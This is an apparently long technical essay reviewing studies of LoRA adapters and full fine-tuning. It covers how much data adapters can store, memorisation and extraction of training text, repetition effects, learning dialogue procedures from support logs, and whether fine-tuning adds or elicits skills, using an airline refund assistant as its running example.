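The benchmark fits at every storage rate. It would fit even in a rank-16 adapter on the attention layers alone, which has 13.6 million parameters, if each parameter stored the 0.53 bits that Tan and colleagues measured for a rank-3 attention adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B. That would leave room for seven benchmarks. Such adapters are sensitive to training settings, though, and the rank-3 adapter stored nothing measurable at a higher learning rate.

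The conclusion about the log is much more fragile. At 2 bits per parameter, the million conversations would fit in an adapter of rank 77. They would also fit at rank 16 if they needed only 0.2 bits per token, which is possible for a log full of greetings and standard paragraphs. Many companies have far smaller logs. The airline's 10,000 refund chats, at 400 tokens each, need at most about 4 million bits at the usual rate. Even a rank-1 adapter can store 5 million, so the argument's second premise is false for this airline.

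### When the log doesn't fit

There is some evidence that limited capacity pushes a model towards learning general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity. When the training data exceeded that capacity, they memorised less about each example and began to learn reusable patterns.

Those were whole models learning language from scratch, whereas an adapter is added to a model that has already learned most of the patterns. Thinking Machines trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 for one pass over two large public datasets, one of instructions and one of reasoning. High-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters eventually fell behind, and those with lower ranks did so sooner. They kept improving, but more slowly, so an adapter reaches its capacity gradually, with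 no sharp point after which only learning rules can help.

An adapter without room for every answer should lose the rare ones first and keep the common ones, which matter most to the airline. If "€180" is right in 5,000 chats, storing it once lowers the loss in all of them, while storing the €290 goodwill payment lowers it in only one. The common answers are also the most likely to appear in a test drawn from the same log. Neither study directly tested whether adapters lose rare answers first.

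### How much of the room training uses

The capacity figures come from very long training. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 94% of 3,200 random sequences, or about 2.1 million bits, which is twice the benchmark, after about 320 passes over the sequences. Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary fine-tuning, in which they used supervised training to fit a rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in three passes over 2,000 prompts.

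Some of the prompts asked for the secret code or ID number of an invented user, which the model could answer only from memory. When a two-digit code appeared four times in the training set, the adapter stored 5.4 of its 6.6 bits on average. Of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number, it stored 4.5 after one appearance, 18.9 after four and 23.8 after sixteen. So after three passes over a log, an adapter may store little of an answer that occurs once, but a few copies can be enough for it to store most of the answer.

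The result was very different for three-digit addition. Accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to about 95%, but the adapter, which had room for several million bits, stored only about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with about 57 bits and stored none of the secret codes and numbers. This is also a counterexample to the fourth premise, because the adapter raised the score with almost no stored answers, yet the original model could already add, and the training mainly adjusted the format of its answers and corrected some errors. The study used synthetic tasks and no user logs.

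Adapters can fail well below their calculated limit. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on two 8-billion-parameter models to store invented phone numbers or false facts. Higher ranks stored more, but at any fixed rank, accuracy fell as the list grew. The lowest ranks failed first, on lists of no more than 20,000 tokens. Lists that short can hold at most about 340,000 bits, while a rank-2 adapter on every linear layer of Llama-3.1-8B should have room for 10 million.

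Back and colleagues also found that adapters with low ranks store the most per parameter. Tan and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured storage differently. Back and colleagues looked for the longest list that an adapter could recall above a set accuracy under one training setup. Tan and colleagues trained for much longer and counted every stored bit, including those of half-learned sequences. The calculation can therefore show that the answers could fit in an adapter, but not that a particular adapter has stored them.

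### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) was for a time the standard reference on how adapters compare with full fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025), adapters learned less than full fine-tuning from mathematics and code but kept more of what the model knew before. Thinking Machines later narrowed the finding that adapters learn less, showing that they match full fine-tuning if they cover all the layers and the dataset doesn't exceed their capacity. The measurements in bits fit both results, since a rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much per parameter as full fine-tuning, while rank-1 and attention-only adapters stored 40% to 50% less.

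Most studies of memorisation find that adapters reproduce less of their training text than fully fine-tuned models do. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and had them generate text freely. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training set, plagiarism software flagged more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's texts as paraphrases of the training text, and almost none of the adapter's. The adapters' output also resembled the training text less when the models were trained on patients' questions and doctors' replies, which are closer to a conversation log.

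That comparison probably underestimates how much adapters can store. Wang and Li put adapters only on the attention layers. They also report one learning rate for all methods, although Thinking Machines found that the best rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Letting a model write freely is also a weak test of what it has stored.

Bossy and colleagues used a harder test, extraction. They fine-tuned models on medical exam questions mixed with real medical records, then prompted the models with the beginnings of those records. Adapters reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with little loss of accuracy, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on rank. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B, where a record counted as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

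| Rank | Records that appeared once | Records that appeared ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

As the adapter's rank increased from 16 to 64, copying of the repeated records rose about seventyfold while accuracy stayed the same, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not notice the increase in copying.

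Membership inference tests on news articles show a similar pattern. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) set its test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts. On GPT-2, the test identified 82.6% of the training texts after full fine-tuning but only 1.5% with an adapter, barely above the 1% expected by chance. On Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, it identified 99.0% after full fine-tuning and 17.6% with an adapter. The protection from an adapter therefore seems to shrink as models grow.

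These studies test whether a model can recite or recognise text. A refund amount is much shorter than a 50-token passage, and an adapter can store short answers after few repetitions, as with the two-digit codes, so an adapter that never recites a chat may still have memorised a refund amount such as "€180".

### What repetition does

Most fine-tuning goes over the data more than once, and the resulting harm may not show up in accuracy scores. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B with 100,000 worked mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 75.6% after three passes and 76.4% after ten. But the perplexity of the reference solutions had risen to about four and a half times its earlier level, meaning the model assigned those solutions a much lower probability.

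Average accuracy on six less closely related mathematics tests fell slightly, from 60.2% to 58.1%, with the largest drop on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, from 17.9% to 12.0%. When the researchers added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", the ten-pass model scored 72.4% on GSM8K and the three-pass model scored 74.1%. The ten-pass model's solutions were also less varied, so drawing several and choosing the best helped less. Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern, and perplexity began to rise earlier.

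The researchers call this over-memorisation. The name is a little misleading, because a model that solves 76% of unseen problems has not just memorised answers. It is better described as having a procedure but relying too much on particular ways of writing it out. The average losses on other tests are small and come from comparing two checkpoints, and one of the six scores rose. Still, they suggest that the airline should stop after a few passes (Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four), even if accuracy on familiar questions is still rising slowly.

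Repetition can also cause damage that only appears after further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three adapters on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems:

- The drilled adapter saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The once-trained adapter saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each.
- The fresh-solution adapter saw the drilled adapter's 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time.

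All three models then solved about 95% of 221 unseen competition problems, as did the original model when it reasoned first. Sheikh continued training each adapter for one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The drilled model fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. Since the fresh-solution model was trained on the same few problems, the repeated texts caused the drop, not the lack of variety in the problems.

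Harsher training made the gap much larger. After 20 updates on puzzles with bare answers, at three times the learning rate, the drilled model solved 22.5% of the problems and the once-trained model solved 94.8%. But the drilled model still had the skill. After a similar stress test with everyday instructions, five updates of reasoning practice closed 98% of the gap between the two models.

Sheikh offers a partial explanation based on how adapters work. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two small matrices, so an update to one has a larger effect when the other is large. Drilling made the matrices larger, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights 1.6 times as far. Merging the drilled adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss from training on the everyday instructions, as expected under this explanation. But under the harsher version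 of that training, the drilled model still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one, so the explanation is incomplete. The damage also varied almost fivefold between sets of drilled problems.

The model in that work could already do the mathematics. On a skill it lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, repetition mainly hindered learning. The model trained with repetition solved 37.9% of new problems, compared with 66.3% for the model trained without it. Neither Sheikh nor Ruan and colleagues used conversation logs, but an airline that updates the same adapter every quarter on chats full of pasted paragraphs would repeat texts in much the same way.

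### Storing a fact and using it

A model can recall a fact when asked for it directly but fail to use it to answer another question. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on thousands of facts, most of them new to the models, such as which protein occurs in embryos and which drug targets that protein. They then asked questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the protein found in embryos. Llama-3.1-8B recalled 98.6% of the single facts but answered only 18.2% of the two-step questions correctly.

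Full fine-tuning stored the facts faster than adapters did, but it didn't reliably make them easier to use. Larger models had the same problem. Limited storage capacity can't be the cause, because the models had already stored both facts.

To find the cause, the researchers copied the model's internal representation of the first item in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another while it answered. This added no new information. With the best choice of layers, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 45.8% of the two-step questions. Their explanation is that training leaves the fact in early or late layers, while the model combines facts in the middle ones. Once the model can recite a fact, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact into the middle layers.

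The 45.8% is an upper limit, since the researchers chose the layers by checking which ones produced the right answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying in the representation of an unrelated fact also raised accuracy, from 12.4% to 19.4%, while copying in the right one raised it to 50.4%. The explanation gets better support from a more practical test, in which the researchers added a term to the training loss that pulls the middle layer's representation of the item towards a later layer's. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, with no copying at test time.

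Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step raised its score from 12.4% to 39.0%. Much of the difficulty thus seems to lie in combining facts without writing out the steps. A model that writes down the first fact can use it to look up the second.

The study used facts from databases rather than user logs, but the airline could easily have the same problem. Some chats might show that a Flex Light ticket counts as a basic fare, and others that basic fares carry a €60 fee. An assistant trained on both could state either fact when asked and still get the refund on a Flex Light ticket wrong. Before concluding that the assistant had learned only old amounts, the airline should ask it for each fact separately, then ask for the refund again with the steps written out.

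## Whether an adapter can learn a multi-step procedure from dialogue

Passengers rarely give the airline all the information it needs in one message. The assistant has to find the booking, ask why the passenger is cancelling, check the conditions, state the amount and wait for the passenger to agree before it cancels anything. It could subtract €60 correctly and still cancel a trip without waiting for that agreement.

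*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to testing whether an adapter can learn a multi-step procedure from conversations. It compares adapters to full fine-tuning on customer-service dialogues, and the adapters did much worse. However, an AI model wrote the dialogues, so they aren't production logs, and the study didn't directly test for memorisation.

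### Dialogues from a hidden flowchart

The researchers drew a flowchart for each of three services. The travel agent collects dates and a budget, asks again for missing details, presents options, and either confirms a booking or loses the customer. The Zoom agent tries fixes one at a time and escalates problems it can't solve. The insurance agent gathers documents, checks coverage and negotiates a settlement.

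| Service | Flowchart | Paths without loops | Training conversations | Conversations per path | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 steps, 3 decision points | 86 | 1,912 | 22 | Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct |
| Zoom support | 14 steps, 3 decision points | 60 | 6,264 | 104 | Qwen3-8B |
| Insurance claims | 55 steps, 6 decision points | 2,381 | 2,700 | 1.1 | Qwen3-8B |

According to *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from May, a program picked a path through the flowchart for each conversation, along with details such as the customer's budget and personality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the dialogue turn by turn, following an instruction for each step. The training text omitted these instructions, so the model had to infer the procedure from the dialogue alone. The airline's model would have to do the same from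 a harder log, in which staff skip steps and customers leave halfway through.

For travel, the researchers trained adapters of rank 16, 32, 64 and 128. For the other two services, they used ranks 32 and 128. Every adapter covered all the linear layers, which avoids the weakness of attention-only adapters. Each model then talked to 200 simulated customers played by Claude, with only a short prompt telling the model what kind of assistant it was. Claude graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on task success, use of the customer's information, consistency, handling of changes, and naturalness. GPT-4.1 regraded every conversation as a check.

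### Finished conversations, wrong steps

On travel, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for task success and the best adapter, at rank 32, scored 2.54.

| Travel booking | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (Claude) | 2.50 | 2.54 | 2.44 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Task success (GPT-4.1) | 3.69 | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Use of customer's information (Claude) | 2.21 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 4.75 |
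| Naturalness (Claude) | 2.44 | 2.29 | 2.19 | 2.03 | 4.12 |

The adapters reached some kind of ending in at least 95% of their conversations, but they often skipped decisions, failed to collect information they needed, or ended too early. The rank-32 adapter came much closer to the comparison score for task success on Zoom support (3.99 against 4.50) than on insurance (1.90 against 4.47). Increasing the rank to 128 raised the insurance score only to 2.10.

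Dennis and colleagues conclude that the adapters kept the original model's ability to hold a conversation but didn't learn the procedure. The naturalness scores fit this conclusion poorly. The adapter scored 2.29 for naturalness. In the companion paper, the same 3-billion-parameter model without any fine-tuning scored 3.96 for naturalness and 3.93 for task success when software told it what to do at each step. Those instructions make the comparison unequal, and neither paper scores the original model with the short prompt alone. Still, an adapter that had only failed to learn the flowchart should sound about as natural as the original model, so the training probably damaged the model's general ability to converse.

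### What a lower loss on unseen text means

The researchers also measured loss per token on 50 held-out conversations. The adapter in this comparison had rank 32.

| Passes over the data | Full fine-tuning, first 4 turns | Full fine-tuning, last 4 turns | Adapter, first 4 turns | Adapter, last 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | 2.01 | 3.30 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
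| 6 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The adapter's lowest loss, averaged over all turns, was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning. Dennis and colleagues infer from this and the adapter's poor behaviour that it memorised local patterns of wording instead of learning how the state of a conversation determines the next step.

Most of the adapter's improvement more likely comes from a general but shallow skill at predicting how Claude writes travel dialogues than from memorised conversations. A model that had only stored its training conversations would improve on unseen ones only where they contained near copies of the old text. Greetings are near copies, and Claude probably reused other phrases too. But the last four turns vary much more, and the adapter predicted them better than full fine-tuning did after each of the six passes. Keeping whole paths out of the training set would help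 to separate this skill from recall of stock phrases, but the researchers don't report such a test.

Learning a shallow skill can lower the loss while behaviour gets worse, because most tokens in a reply don't affect what the assistant does. Suppose a reply has 40 tokens, and one of them determines whether the assistant asks for a missing date or books the trip. Model A gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 at each of the other 39 positions and 0.1 at the decisive one. Model B gives it 0.5 at each of the 39 and 0.9 at the decisive one. Model A has the lower total loss, about 22 nats compared with 27, but is much less likely to take the right action.

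Model A: (39 × 0.51 + 2.30) / 40 ≈ 0.56

Model B: (39 × 0.69 + 0.11) / 40 ≈ 0.68

Model A has the lower loss and takes the wrong step nine times out of ten.

The loss also measures how well the model predicts each reply when the conversation before it is correct and written by Claude. With a customer, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. If it chose the right step in 95% of its replies, and its mistakes were independent, it would make no errors across eleven replies in only 57% of conversations.

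Other studies have also found changes in loss that did not match changes in accuracy. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), fine-tuning on real people's comments cut the loss on unseen comments from 4.35 to 2.51, but accuracy at predicting a person's stance was 19.5%, compared with 27.8% for the original model. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their loss on unseen text had begun to rise. A model gets such a question right if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than the others, even if the probability of every option has fallen.

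Dennis and colleagues emphasise the adapter's loss on the last four turns, which rose from 0.92 to 0.97 after the third pass while the loss for full fine-tuning kept falling. The rise is a sign of overfitting, and some memorisation may well have begun at that point. But it is weak evidence that the adapter lost track of the conversation, since its loss on those turns was still lower than that of full fine-tuning. Those turns also contain farewells and made-up itineraries, which are easy or hard to predict for reasons unrelated to tracking the conversation.

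### Training length, learning rate, grading and size

For full fine-tuning, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen conversations, which came after about four passes. For the travel adapters, they report 20 passes and don't mention selecting a checkpoint this way. If they graded the adapters after the twentieth pass, the loss of 0.81 and the task score of 2.54 come from different versions of the adapter. The contrast between low loss and bad behaviour might then disappear, because the loss had already risen back to 0.86 by the sixth pass. Grading the version from the third pass would settle this with little extra work.

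The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible cause. Dennis and colleagues used a single rate for all adapters, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, in line with Thinking Machines' rule of thumb. But they also set α to twice the rank, so the multiplier α/r was 2 at every rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, show that with a constant multiplier and the usual starting values (A random, B zero), the best learning rate η falls as the rank rises:

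η ∝ 1/√r

The learning rate should therefore be cut by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, when going from rank 16 to rank 128. A rate that suited rank 16 would be nearly three times too high at rank 128, which could explain why the travel scores fell as the adapters grew. Too little storage space could not explain the fall, since larger adapters have more of it. The learning rate probably doesn't explain all the results, because rank 128 did slightly better than rank 32 on Zoom and insurance.

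The researchers reject this explanation because the adapter's loss had already reached its minimum, so they argue that a different learning rate would not have fixed its behaviour. This conflicts with their main finding that a low loss is weak evidence of how well a model follows a procedure. If that finding is right, the low loss can't show that the learning rate was right for learning to follow one.

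The choice of judge affects the size of the gap much more than its direction. At rank 32, the average gap across the five scores was 1.94 points on travel, 0.90 on Zoom and 2.17 on insurance with Claude as judge. With GPT-4.1 it was 0.84, 0.22 and 0.85. Dennis and colleagues explain that Claude penalised contradictions and invented details, while GPT-4.1 gave more credit for going through the stages. Claude had also written the training data and played the customers, so it may favour replies that resemble its own. Scores from either judge can't replace checking the booking itself. In a sample conversation from the companion paper, the assistant got full marks for task success even though it placed Kyoto's Gion Festival, which is in July, in late May or early June.

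Model size alone explains little, because the larger model had both the smallest and the largest gap. The number of training conversations per path fits the results better. Zoom had 104 per path and the smallest gap, while insurance had about one and, under Claude's grading, the largest gap. But full fine-tuning worked on the same insurance data, so adapters may just need more examples. Testing this would require training on several dataset sizes for one service.

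### Does the weight change have to be high-rank?

The paper's title rests on a separate analysis of the weights. The researchers subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions of different strengths, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The share of the change that the strongest r directions account for is

E(r) = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

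A rank-128 adapter can copy at most 43% of the change for travel, 51% for Zoom and 43% for insurance, whatever its learning rate. Dennis and colleagues take this as proof that the failure is structural.

An adapter could still follow the procedure well despite the mathematical limit on how closely it can copy one particular weight change. A different, simpler change might produce the same behaviour, and much of the full change may do nothing useful. *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on other tasks by reducing the changes from full fine-tuning to rank 32, which kept only 35% to 44% of the change by the same measure. On medical exam questions, one of Amazon's Nova models scored 63.4% before the reduction and 64.1% after it. Most other scores barely moved, though exact matches on one set of financial questions fell from 62.5% to 55.2%.

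Those tasks needed a single answer rather than a conversation, and the original models had scored near zero on several of them mainly because they had not been given the format. Keeping to a format may take fewer directions in weight space than following a flowchart. Dennis and colleagues could test this by reducing their fully fine-tuned models to rank 128 and running them on the same 200 customers. If the reduced models still scored above 4, the structural argument would fail.

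### The order in which parts of a procedure appear

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested more directly what an adapter learns about a procedure in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (July 2026). They invented 25 procedures, such as one in which a device is ready only after setup, activation and verification. They trained rank-8 adapters on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with one to twelve examples of each procedure. The model then had to read a description and answer with the procedure's result, or with a label meaning the procedure was incomplete.

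| Training examples per procedure | Familiar wording | Paraphrase | New contexts | Incomplete procedures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 2.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 56.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 83.3% |
| 12 | 100% | 66.4% | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Success on familiar wording came first. After two examples the model got 40% of those cases right, almost no paraphrases, and failed to reject nearly every incomplete procedure. Paraphrases, new contexts and rejection all improved sharply at four examples. After that the model kept getting slightly better at new contexts but worse at rejecting procedures with a missing or misplaced step. (The original model's perfect rejection score means little, because it got no complete procedure right.)

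A test that used only familiar wording would have given the adapter a perfect score at eight examples, even though the adapter failed about a third of the paraphrases and new contexts. The decline in rejection also matters for the airline, because a log full of completed refunds could teach an assistant to complete refunds too readily.

The study gives some reason to doubt that procedures need a high rank. In repeated runs with eight examples, a rank-2 adapter got 70% of new contexts right and rejected 87% of incomplete procedures, compared with 69% and 75% for a rank-8 adapter. The position of the adapters mattered more than their rank. When only a quarter of the layers had adapters, those in the middle of the model got 62% of new contexts right and those near the input got 34%. The middle layers did better in all five models tested. But each description fitted in one message, so the model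 never had to follow a procedure across turns. The study also didn't include user data or a comparison with full fine-tuning.

### Contrary results

Nobody appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of Dennis and colleagues' experiment, but several results on other tasks conflict with the broad claim that adapters can't learn multi-step procedures.

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (November 2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues trained adapters on a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to solve two kinds of spatial puzzle. The first gave map coordinates and the direction an observer was facing, and asked whether a landmark was ahead, behind, left or right. The second, StepGame, required chaining together statements about who stands where. With worked solutions in the training data, a rank-1 adapter raised accuracy from 22.1% to 100% on the first puzzle and from 33.7% to 98.8% on StepGame.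 With answers alone, even a rank-16 adapter reached only 24% on the first and 12% on StepGame.

The adapters learned a procedure with a narrow range. On StepGame, they scored 82% on sentence patterns they hadn't trained on, but 42% on harder levels. When the researchers left out certain combinations of heading and answer, two adapters got 50% and 33% of those cases right. One correctly wrote that south is to the right of an observer facing east, but then concluded that south was behind. The adapters also used the StepGame method where it didn't apply. Asked which of two points was closer to a third, they answered with a direction, and accuracy fell from over 90% to between 0% and 2%.

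The worked solutions suggest another explanation for the travel result. Dennis and colleagues' dialogues, like most support logs, showed what the agent did at each turn but never why. A fully fine-tuned model could infer the reasons, but a model trained with an adapter perhaps could not. The format of *PFDial* (2025) would help to test this. Each of its 12,705 training examples includes the flowchart, the current step and the next step along with the reply. If adapters caught up with full fine-tuning once the travel dialogues named the steps, the problem would be inferring a hidden procedure rather than having enough rank to carry one out.

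*SRPO* (2026), which trains a model on reflections about its own attempts, reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition. In *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026), an adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning at planning how to answer questions about images. After training, the model with the adapter could still answer ordinary image questions properly, but the fully fine-tuned model could not. Neither task involves a long conversation with a customer.

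*Spec-TOD* (2025) is closer to the airline's case. It trained adapters on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about bookings and local services, where the model has to keep a list of what the customer wants. Quadrupling the rank from 16 to 64 raised the share of turns with a completely correct list only from 46.9% to 47.9%.

### The turn that reveals the state

The state of a refund case is the set of facts and decisions so far that affect the next step. The model has all the earlier messages in its input, but it has to work out which ones still apply. The first test of this comes when the correct reply depends on something the passenger said earlier and didn't repeat. A greeting or a request for the booking number doesn't test it, because either is right in almost any case.

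Suppose a passenger asks for a refund on a €431 ticket, well over a week before departure, and the assistant offers €371 after subtracting a €60 fee. She then says that €431 was her husband's fare and hers was €317. She asks about another flight, which the assistant quotes at €298, and then asks how much she would get back. The right answer is €257. An assistant that says €371 is still using the old fare, one that says €238 has subtracted the fee from the most recent price, and one that says €180 has probably given the most common refund in the log.

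The correction makes this a demanding test. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that models accumulate information over a conversation instead of overwriting it, and that a value the user has replaced can still influence what the model does later. *StateWise* (2026) builds dialogues in which users add, change and withdraw requirements. A conversation counts as a success only if the model meets every current requirement at every turn and never goes back to an outdated one.

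Pairs of conversations can test actions in the same way. In one, the passenger mentions in her second message that she has already flown the outbound leg. In the other, she hasn't flown yet and her ticket qualifies for cancellation. Both end with "Yes, please cancel it." Under the airline policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI service agents, the assistant must transfer the first passenger to a human and may cancel for the second. The booking software doesn't check this rule. An assistant that responds only to the latest message will do the same thing in both conversations.

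A third version could end with the passenger asking about her luggage before she has agreed to anything. The policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires an explicit yes before any change to a booking, so the assistant should answer the question without changing the booking. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese dialogues, recommends training data that rewards models for waiting until such conditions are met. Refund logs may contain few clear examples, since no cancellation is recorded when staff rightly wait.

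## Whether fine-tuning adds a skill or brings out one the model had

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the airline's assistant starts waiting for a clear yes in refund chats. It may have learned to do this from the training, or it may already have been able to ask for confirmation and the training only made it do so in these chats. The second case is called elicitation, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much of fine-tuning's effect it explains.

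### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether weaker models could acquire ChatGPT's abilities by training on its replies. Their main dataset had about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with Discord chatbots. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. The paper doesn't mention adapters and has no test for memorised answers.

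Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. The replies were also close to ChatGPT's in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained copy and 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the same kind of training made the models worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

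| Fine-tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Fine-tuning on the broad conversations didn't help on a coding test or on MMLU either. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly trains it to retrieve knowledge it already has.

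The factual test counts only exact matches, so a model's score can change with its answer format even if its knowledge doesn't. Learning to answer in confident paragraphs can lower the score, and training on short answers can raise it. Format is less likely to explain the lack of progress in coding.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from forums and how-to sites, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing set of language tasks.

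On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and Bard's in 58%. The model also did better than one of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. None of its own 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, yet it could hold a coherent conversation, and adding 30 handwritten dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty dialogues can't contain the replies to most new conversations, so this is good evidence that the model had most of the ability before fine-tuning.

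The preference scores are weaker evidence. They come from the same kind of test that made the ChatGPT imitators look nearly as good as ChatGPT, so they can't show whether LIMA was as capable as its rivals or only sounded like them.

Both papers suggested that a modest amount of fine-tuning changes how a model replies much more than what it can do. Later results on reasoning traces complicated this, because scores on hard mathematics rose sharply after training on a few thousand traces, or even 1,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains such a result as elicitation, arguing that the 1,000 examples taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do. Other researchers concluded the opposite from tasks on which performance kept improving with much more training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues,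 2026) reports their argument that performance should level off quickly if the model already had the ability.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines which part of a reasoning trace a model learns from. It uses long traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, in which the model tries an approach, reconsiders it, goes back and checks. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of the R1 traces raised its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 16.7% to 56.7%.

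Adapters worked about as well as full fine-tuning. With 17,000 QwQ traces, a rank-64 adapter and full fine-tuning both scored 33.3% on AIME. On MATH500, a larger set of competition problems, the adapter scored 86.6% and full fine-tuning scored 87.8%.

Li and colleagues then took 4,618 correct QwQ traces and damaged them in different ways before training on them. For one comparison, they instead trained on the same number of traces with wrong answers. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

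| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

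(The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces with wrong final answers reduced the gain by only about a quarter. Memorising wrong answers would not help a model solve new problems, so memorised answers can't explain the improvement. Shuffling the steps in the traces removed most of the gain. The model trained on shuffled traces still wrote long replies that used the phrases of reasoning, but not in an order that made sense. Over 92% of its replies began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

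Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The digit experiment doesn't quite support the second claim. When 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, the correct digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, while each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. A model that fits this data closely will therefore still give the correct digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, each has a probability of 0.1, and the model learns to write nonsense. That would explain why accuracy falls so abruptly between 70% and 100%. The steps can contain many errors, but the correct content still has to be more likely than any particular error.

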